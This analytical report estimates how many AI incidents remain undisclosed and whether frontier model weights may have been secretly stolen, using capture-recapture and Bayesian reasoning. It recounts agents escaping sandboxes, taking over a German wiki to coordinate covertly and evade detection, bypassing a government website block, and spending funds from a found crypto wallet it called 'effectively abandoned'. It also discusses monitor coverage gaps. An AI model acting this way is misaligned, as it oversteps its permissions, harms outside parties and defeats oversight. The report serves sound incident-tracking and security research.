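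Even if each incident had exactly a 20% chance of becoming public, ten known incidents would be consistent with a total of about 30 to 90. The larger problem is that the public reporting rate for AI developers is unknown. The 20% figure for Hive's victims measures reports to the authorities, not to the public.

The method also assumes that all incidents are equally likely to become public. Of the six documented break-ins and insider cases, two were break-ins by security companies that wanted publicity. Dividing all six by a 20% chance of disclosure gives 30 incidents, but that total includes eight hidden break-ins by such companies, which are unlikely to have kept them quiet. If their break-ins always become public and each of the other four incidents had a 20% chance of doing so, the estimated total is 22.

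Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October, about 24% of the 80 that California cited a month later. The two figures count different things, so this percentage is not OpenAI's reporting rate. OpenAI's page includes cases in which a model misled its user without leaving the company's systems, which may not count as losing control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

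The 80 also include only what OpenAI had found by then. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out his company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If he is right, other developers may have similar totals that no state has yet asked for.

### Multiplying a failure rate by the number of runs

Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the share of test runs in which a model misbehaves by the number of runs. The most alarming figure published so far uses this reasoning. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said that many were not yet public and that the total could grow.

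Mills illustrated the scale with a figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. She wrote that because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, even a small percentage can amount to tens of thousands of incidents. At 1.5%, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, so her claim is plausible for a large developer.

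But the 1.5% applies only to adversarial experiments, in which the model could not solve the task without escaping, and most runs are not like that. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spread over six runs. A 1.5% rate would have meant more than 2,100 runs with an escape attempt.

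The UK AI Security Institute's tests point the other way. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe these tests as the only part of the public record with a known number of runs, though Anthropic's review now also gives one.

| Source of the rate | What it measures | Rate | Cases implied by 100,000 runs |
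|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of past tests | Runs in which a model reached real outside systems | 0.004% | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 experiments | Attempts to escape when no other solution existed | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Runs with any unsanctioned action, with internet access | 8.2% | 8,200 |

The highest rate is nearly 2,000 times the lowest, because the tests were designed differently and counted different behaviour. An estimate of hidden incidents therefore has to use a rate measured on the same kind of runs it covers. Companies have not published how many runs of each kind they carry out.

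Most of the episodes Mills described are also not breaches, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. They include failed attempts to get around safeguards, and an agent that fails to escape a sandbox has not entered anyone's system. Some come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Some of the episodes were probably breaches, since the sources' list included website hijacking and activity outside the laboratory. The number depends on what share involved getting into an outsider's system. If there were 20,000 episodes, a share of one in 1,000 would mean 20 breaches, and one in 100 would mean 200. Both shares are hypothetical, and only the companies have the records needed to calculate the real one.

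Companies also decide which incidents to call breaches. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI did not consider any of its agents' dealings with US government websites to be breaches. A developer could accurately count the incidents it considers breaches and still leave out some that a website's owner would include.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for incidents if two groups compile lists independently. If the lists contain A and B incidents and have M in common, the estimated total is

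(A × B) ÷ M

Suppose one group lists 12 incidents, another lists 10, and four appear on both lists. The second group found four of the first group's 12, so it seems to find about a third of all incidents. If its 10 incidents are a third of the total, there are about 30. The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, which leaves about 12 that neither group found. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to about 28.

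This method doesn't need a reporting rate from another industry, but it does need the lists to be independent. If the second group used the first list as a guide, it would find more of the same incidents, and the estimate would fall even though the true number had not changed. If the lists shared eight incidents instead of four, for example, the estimate would drop to 15. The lists would name 14 incidents between them, so only one would seem to be hidden.

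Something like this happened when researchers searched for websites that OpenAI's agents had used. Andrew Yoon counted 18, and Sydney Von Arx's group counted 23. But Satter and Seetharaman reported that many investigators had searched other sites for text that agents left on the German wiki, and that most of them found the same core set of sites. If 15 sites were on both lists, the formula would give a total of about 28, only two more than the lists together contain. An agent that left different text could have used any number of sites that neither search would detect.

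An estimate can also be too high. If one group looks only for thefts by employees and the other only for escaped agents, their lists will barely overlap, however complete they are. If the lists shared one incident instead of four, the estimate would rise from 30 to 120.

Comparing OpenAI's internal list with the cases Transluce found in public web archives might help estimate how many incidents remain hidden. Transluce and OpenAI used different records, although Transluce's later finds may have prompted some of OpenAI's searches. OpenAI has acknowledged that some cases appear on both lists. If it published the number of shared cases and the length of its own list for the same period, outsiders could estimate the total without learning any victim's name. The estimate would cover only activity that could leave traces on public websites.

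### What further searching has turned up

A search that is close to finding everything should turn up fewer new cases each time. Suppose a company finds ten incidents, and an equally thorough second search of the same records finds five more. Each search seems to find half of what is left, so about five remain. In general, if the first search finds C1 and the second finds C2, the total is

C1² ÷ (C1 − C2)

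Anthropic's two searches found three incidents and then one, which gives an estimated total of 4.5, so the company may have missed one or none. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because the numbers are tiny and the second search may have been more thorough than the first. It also covers only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for making the calculation possible. The summary of its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* ends by encouraging other AI labs to do similar reviews.

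OpenAI's disclosure page began with six incidents on 16 September and had 19 a month later. The formula gives no meaningful answer when the second number is larger than the first, because there is no sign yet that the hidden incidents are running out.

However, the page shows when OpenAI published cases, which can be long after it found them, so part of the increase could be a backlog of known cases passing through the company's new procedure. Forlini reported that the four cases added in the week of 16 October all happened in June, and that OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September, so the increase was not only a backlog.

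OpenAI rated two of the four later cases as critical. In one of those two, a model got round a block on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another of the four, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Its written reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

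Because OpenAI did not name the government website, outsiders cannot tell whether the hospital case is new or one they had already heard about from someone else. Withholding the name may protect the victim, but it makes any count of OpenAI's incidents less reliable.

Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds an intrusion involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only after outsiders had reported it. The company also said that its first six reports were not a complete account and did not reflect the full range of severity. A reader who took them for a random sample would probably underestimate the worst incidents.

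### What incident databases can count

Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that links each entry to news articles. The monitor's descriptions are labelled as AI-generated and can be badly wrong.

The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the takeover of the German wiki, which happened between May and July 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* gives May 2023 as the start. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

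These mistakes affect any estimate that uses the monitor. Counting entries would make one incident look like two or three, and the wrong dates would create a false spike in incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2023. Wrong dates can also stop a researcher from recognising that two lists describe the same event. In the example of lists with 12 and 10 incidents, missing two of the four matches would double the estimate to 60.

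The main limitation of a database that draws on news reports is that it cannot include an incident no reporter has heard of, and better editing would not fix this. The overlap between two such databases could be used to estimate only how many incidents have been in the news, because both databases miss the same hidden ones.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more selective list. By mid-2026 it contained 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception. METR scores each case on how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to hide, which makes the list more useful for judging severity, but it still includes only documented incidents.

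The published totals differ mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | 18 | Incidents from February to September 2026 with an accessible primary source |
| OpenAI's disclosure page, mid-October 2026 | 19 | Misalignment cases that OpenAI chose to publish |
| METR | 44 | Documented cases of agents acting against users' intentions |
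| California's lawsuit | More than 80 | Times OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing |
| Axios | Tens of thousands | Problematic steps by models, including failed attempts |

None of these lists is designed to record break-ins by people or thefts by employees. The public record of those incidents consists of a few news stories and court cases.

### The dark figure argument

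*Deviant Machines*, by the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid, argues that the public record of incidents is inherently incomplete because the company operating an agent also controls the logs, decides what to call an event and chooses when to publish it. It calls the hidden incidents a "dark figure", criminologists' term for crimes that never enter the statistics. Police statistics are also incomplete, but suspects do not normally control police records.

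They support the argument with examples of records that turned out to be incomplete, such as Anthropic's first search. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company later recovered. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's published cases, monitors covered only 20% of the samples.

If a monitor reads a random 20% of samples and recognises every problem it reads, it has an 80% chance of missing a problem that occurs once, an 11% chance of missing one that occurs ten times, and almost no chance of missing one that occurs 100 times. Such a monitor is good at finding recurring problems but is likely to miss a single serious event. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, according to a company statement that Forlini quotes, so this gap should be smaller for recent incidents than for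 those of early 2026.

The argument that the record is incomplete is convincing, but it does not estimate how many incidents are missing. Lemieux and Abouzeid say their data cannot show how common such incidents are, because they could study only cases that someone had noticed and disclosed. Their examples also vary in how well they support the argument. Hugging Face's missing secrets show that the company underestimated the damage from an attack it already knew about, but they are not evidence of a second attack.

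They conclude that a good reporting system would count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures. Outsiders would then have a denominator and could estimate a rate from a figure such as six bad runs in 141,006, instead of knowing only that there were six incidents.

### The case that the serious incidents are already out

Mills reported that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. They expect later disclosures to be less severe because the company has improved its controls and because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. The dates give this view some support, since most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, before it tightened its research systems. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If that works, the number of old incidents is limited and there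 will eventually be none left to find.

Recent scrutiny also supports this view. Since July, several developers have searched their logs, and journalists, volunteers and a state attorney general have looked into OpenAI. In September the company said it had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. An attack by some 700 agents over several days leaves a lot of evidence in both the attacker's and the victim's records. It would be surprising if OpenAI had missed another one of that size after months of looking.

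But earlier reassurances were followed by more disclosures. At the end of July, a source told Reuters that other cases found in OpenAI's review were limited in scope and that none of the agents were believed to have left the company's network, CTech reported. The source may have been right about those cases, but within two months the public had learned of the German wiki, the Australian health portal and the users' images.

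The argument is also much weaker for smaller attacks and for incidents caused by people. A single agent that enters one poorly monitored website leaves little trace, and OpenAI took two or three months to find the hospital and cryptocurrency cases. The searches since July make it unlikely that another attack on the scale of Hugging Face remains hidden, but they are almost no evidence about theft by employees or break-ins by outsiders, because agents' logs would not show an employee copying files or a foreign spy reading Slack.

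### Evidence that would change the estimate

California's lawsuit could soon produce the most useful evidence, because a court can order OpenAI to describe the 80 or more cases. So far the company has given the state mostly public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", according to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state therefore has a count of the cases but little idea of how serious they were. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

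OpenAI has also started a pilot programme that lets four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that they will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. They will be much better placed to find hidden incidents than the reviewers who spent six days on the Hugging Face attack. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or to protect its intellectual property. Finding nothing new would be stronger evidence that few incidents remain hidden if the organisations chose which periods to examine.

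The table shows which findings would push the estimate up or down.

| Evidence | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of OpenAI's 80 or more cases | Many involved outsiders' systems or data | Most stayed inside OpenAI's own test machines |
| Outside reviewers with internal access | They find serious cases missing from OpenAI's own list | They choose where to look and find nothing new |
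| Number of matches between OpenAI's list and Transluce's | Few matches | Many matches, in searches that did not prompt each other |
| Repeated searches of the same logs | Later searches keep finding as many cases | Later searches find almost none |
| Numbers of runs searched by Google, Meta and OpenAI | More incidents per run than Anthropic found | A similar or lower rate over millions of runs |
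| Share-sale documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | They reveal an old theft or break-in | They mention none, though lawyers may have judged one immaterial |
| California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027 | It includes incidents that nobody had heard of | Little effect, because the legal definition is so narrow |

Learning of an old break-in would change the estimate more than new reports about agents would. If a theft or intrusion from 2024 or 2025 became public now, it would be the third known case to stay hidden for more than a year. The estimate of q would rise from 10% to 15%, and the chance of at least one such incident a year among five developers would rise from 41% to 56%.

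## Whether a leading model could have been stolen in secret

The theft of a leading model's weights is the most serious incident that could still be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### The record since then

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had announced the theft of a leading model. The people who used Anthropic's Mythos without permission in April had no copy of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the unauthorized use from an outside tip. The users had access for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog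 rud.is's reading of the company's own account.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals took datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that they also gained access to some "partially created" models. Nobody has said that any of these models belonged to a frontier developer.

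Some people believe a theft has already happened. In April 2025, Gladstone AI, the firm that interviewed AI company staff for the State Department, published a partly redacted report, *America's Superintelligence Project*. War on the Rocks (2025) read it as saying that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to American model weights. The report itself states that security at the leading developers is far from what they would need against a determined foreign government.

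Gladstone's most concrete example is weaker than either claim. According to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, national security officials and data centre operators told Gladstone about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. The public version names neither the company nor the stolen material, which could have been model weights or something much less valuable. OpenAI said that Gladstone's claims about its own security appeared outdated. Gladstone also advises the government on AI security, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious.

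### Why a theft could stay unknown

Copying a model leaves the developer's own version working, so to discover the theft the company would have to notice the copying or recognise its model in someone else's hands. A criminal gang that wanted a ransom would have to contact the company, but a foreign intelligence service would benefit from staying silent. If the developer knew about the theft, it would tighten its security, and the service might lose the chance to steal the next model.

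The thief would also not need to release the model. A government could use it for hacking or weapons research, or let its own engineers study it. In a 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, gave the example of the F-35 fighter, many of whose designs China stole and used in a similar-looking aircraft. A stolen model would be harder to spot than an aircraft because it can run in a data centre that no outsider enters.

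Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argues that most attacks by governments are never detected. He compares leaked lists of US National Security Agency targets with publicly known attacks, and finds that most of the targets were never publicly reported. That is good evidence that such attacks stay secret, but it doesn't show that the victims failed to detect them, because some may have found the intruder and kept quiet.

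A developer's statement that it has seen no sign of theft also depends on its records. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block dangerous biology requests had been off for nearly a year on the platforms its outside contractors used. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the company from logging what they would have caught. Anthropic reviewed the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

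### The official who saw no look-alikes

Edouard Harris of Gladstone told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one AI lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The story is third-hand, from an insider describing someone else's conversation, and Harris did not name the lab. His brother Jeremie, Gladstone's chief executive, said the general reasoning was that China must not have stolen anything, because no Chinese model had matched the lab's on public rankings.

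This argument would be sound if a thief would probably have published the stolen model, or something recognisably built from it. A government that stole a model for its spies or its army would publish neither. A company selling products based on stolen weights would have a strong reason to train them further first, because the developer could easily recognise an exact copy.

By 2026 the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. But distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could also explain the similarity, and it requires access only to the model's answers. A White House official said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had done this, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland). China rejects claims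 that its developers have used distillation unfairly. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Even distillation is hard to prove from the finished model. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes research suggesting that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had learned from American models' private reasoning, but the researchers called their evidence "suggestive but inconclusive". The presence or absence of a Chinese model that resembles an American one is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone stole weights.

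### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The table uses Dean's (2025) summary of this scale in *Security Forecast*, which supplements AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | What such attackers can spend |
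|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 over several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 over several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million over several months, with about 10 experts |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million over a year, with about 100 people |
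| 5 | The most capable governments on their highest priorities | Up to $1 billion over several years, with about 1,000 people |

Estimates of developers' security levels have risen slowly. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3. In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. Two people familiar with recent security assessments told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or slightly below level 3, according to ProtoThema's account of *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (4 December 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, also puts frontier developers broadly at level 3, with some of Anthropic's controls closer to level 4.

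Ladish and Dean were guessing from outside, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. But Anthropic's own statements are consistent with their claims, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own security weaknesses. In its August report, Anthropic says its current protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that use previously unknown flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

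Google has set its security targets using RAND's levels, and some are low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind planned for protection "generally aligned" with level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks. The company recommended level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but only if the whole industry adopted it. Google's actual security may be better than its targets require.

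Stronger security would cost a lot. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said that stopping governments from stealing weights would need "extreme" measures, which seemed incompatible with fast development in the near term. Ladish guessed that security level 5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for that level, was published in May, so developers are still agreeing on what it would involve.

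These ratings make a successful theft by a government plausible. They don't show that any government has tried, and a company can have weak security for years without a theft.

### Reasons to doubt that it has happened

Dean assumes that a leading model's weights take up about two terabytes. With a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day on data leaving the servers that hold them, a full copy would take 200 days to get out, and someone would have that long to notice. Anthropic restricts outgoing traffic, requires two people to approve access to weights, and lets only approved software run on the machines that hold them. It lists ten such controls in its report but redacted caveats to six of them, so outsiders can't tell how complete the controls are.

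More than a few people may have access to a leading model's weights. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading company could work with its weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. He also assumed that about 0.5% of staff with sensitive access were passing secrets to a rival, a rate he based loosely on spies in the Manhattan Project. Together, these assumptions imply about five people. But someone who can use weights in an experiment can't necessarily copy them out of the company. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, for example, did not include a finished model.

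A foreign government may also have easier ways to get much of what it wants than stealing a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its research methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Dean estimates that the most important ideas from a month of research might fit into 10 kilobytes, about 200 million times less than the weights. A spy with one good source could collect such ideas for years. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is another route, and Chinese developers already have strong models of their own.

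Anthropic argues that stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies make distillation harder and check their customers more closely. If so, the steps developers are now taking against distillation could make theft more likely.

American intelligence agencies might discover a theft that the company had missed by spying on the thief. The government has agreed to share information with developers to help them stop distillation, and could do the same to help them stop the theft of weights. Dean expects the government would learn of a Chinese theft within a month. But an agency might not warn the company if doing so would reveal its source, and a company that received a warning might have to keep it secret. The House committee's report has a classified annex, so some officials know things about this subject that the public does not.

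The law might not force a company to disclose a theft it knew about, because no American law clearly requires an unlisted developer to report one unless it leads to injury or death. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers should have to report any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. The proposal is slight evidence that Anthropic is not hiding a past theft, since such a rule could embarrass a company that was.

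### What forecasters expect

Dean's forecast describes a future theft. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027, and the US government then helps the company improve its security. The scenario is a story based on probabilities, so there is no formal way to settle whether it was right. But Dean expected American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, which is close to what the Financial Times reported. He also polled people at AI security workshops and found a strong consensus that a government would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, though they also know more about it.

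In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance at 41% that a leading developer would announce before 2027 that hackers had stolen a model's weights. The market resolves "yes" only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes that the weights of one of its proprietary models were stolen. A theft that the company missed or concealed would not count, and theft by an employee might not count as a cyberattack.

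The market price is hard to trust as an estimate. A company is unlikely to announce a theft it doesn't believe happened, so a 41% chance of an announcement implies that a theft is at least about that likely. If traders also thought that only 30% of thefts would become public, they would have to believe a theft was almost certain. The market is small and uses play money, and two traders who explained their reasoning put the chance much lower, at 18% and about 25%.

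### How much the silence lowers the estimate

Suppose that, before considering the lack of news, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief has copied a leading model's weights, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Both figures are invented. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, a theft has happened in 100, becoming public in 30 and staying secret in 70. No theft has become public, which rules out those 30 worlds and leaves 970. A theft has happened in 70 of these, so the chance of a theft is now 70 ÷ 970, or about 7%.

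If p is the starting estimate and s is the chance that a theft would have surfaced, the estimate after hearing nothing is

p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)

| Chance that a theft would have surfaced (s) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Silence is strong evidence against a theft only when s is high, so the security official's argument is weak. If a thief would have released a recognisable model only 10% of the time, the lack of such a release lowers a starting estimate of the probability of theft from 10% to about 9%.

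A theft surfaces only if somebody notices it and the news then gets out. If each of those had a probability of 55%, s would be about 30%. If better monitoring raised the chance of noticing to 90%, s would be about 50% and the final estimate would be 5%. If the news also got out 90% of the time, because the law required companies to announce thefts or protected employees who revealed them, s would be 81% and the estimate would fall to 2%.

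The value of s also depends on how long ago the theft happened. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum and Ding's theft each stayed hidden for more than a year. A theft from 2023 has had several years to become public, but one from November 2026 has had a few weeks. If s were 5% for such a recent theft, the lack of any report would lower an estimate of 10% only to 9.5%. The most recent models are also the most capable, so the lack of a report is least reassuring about the models a thief would most want.
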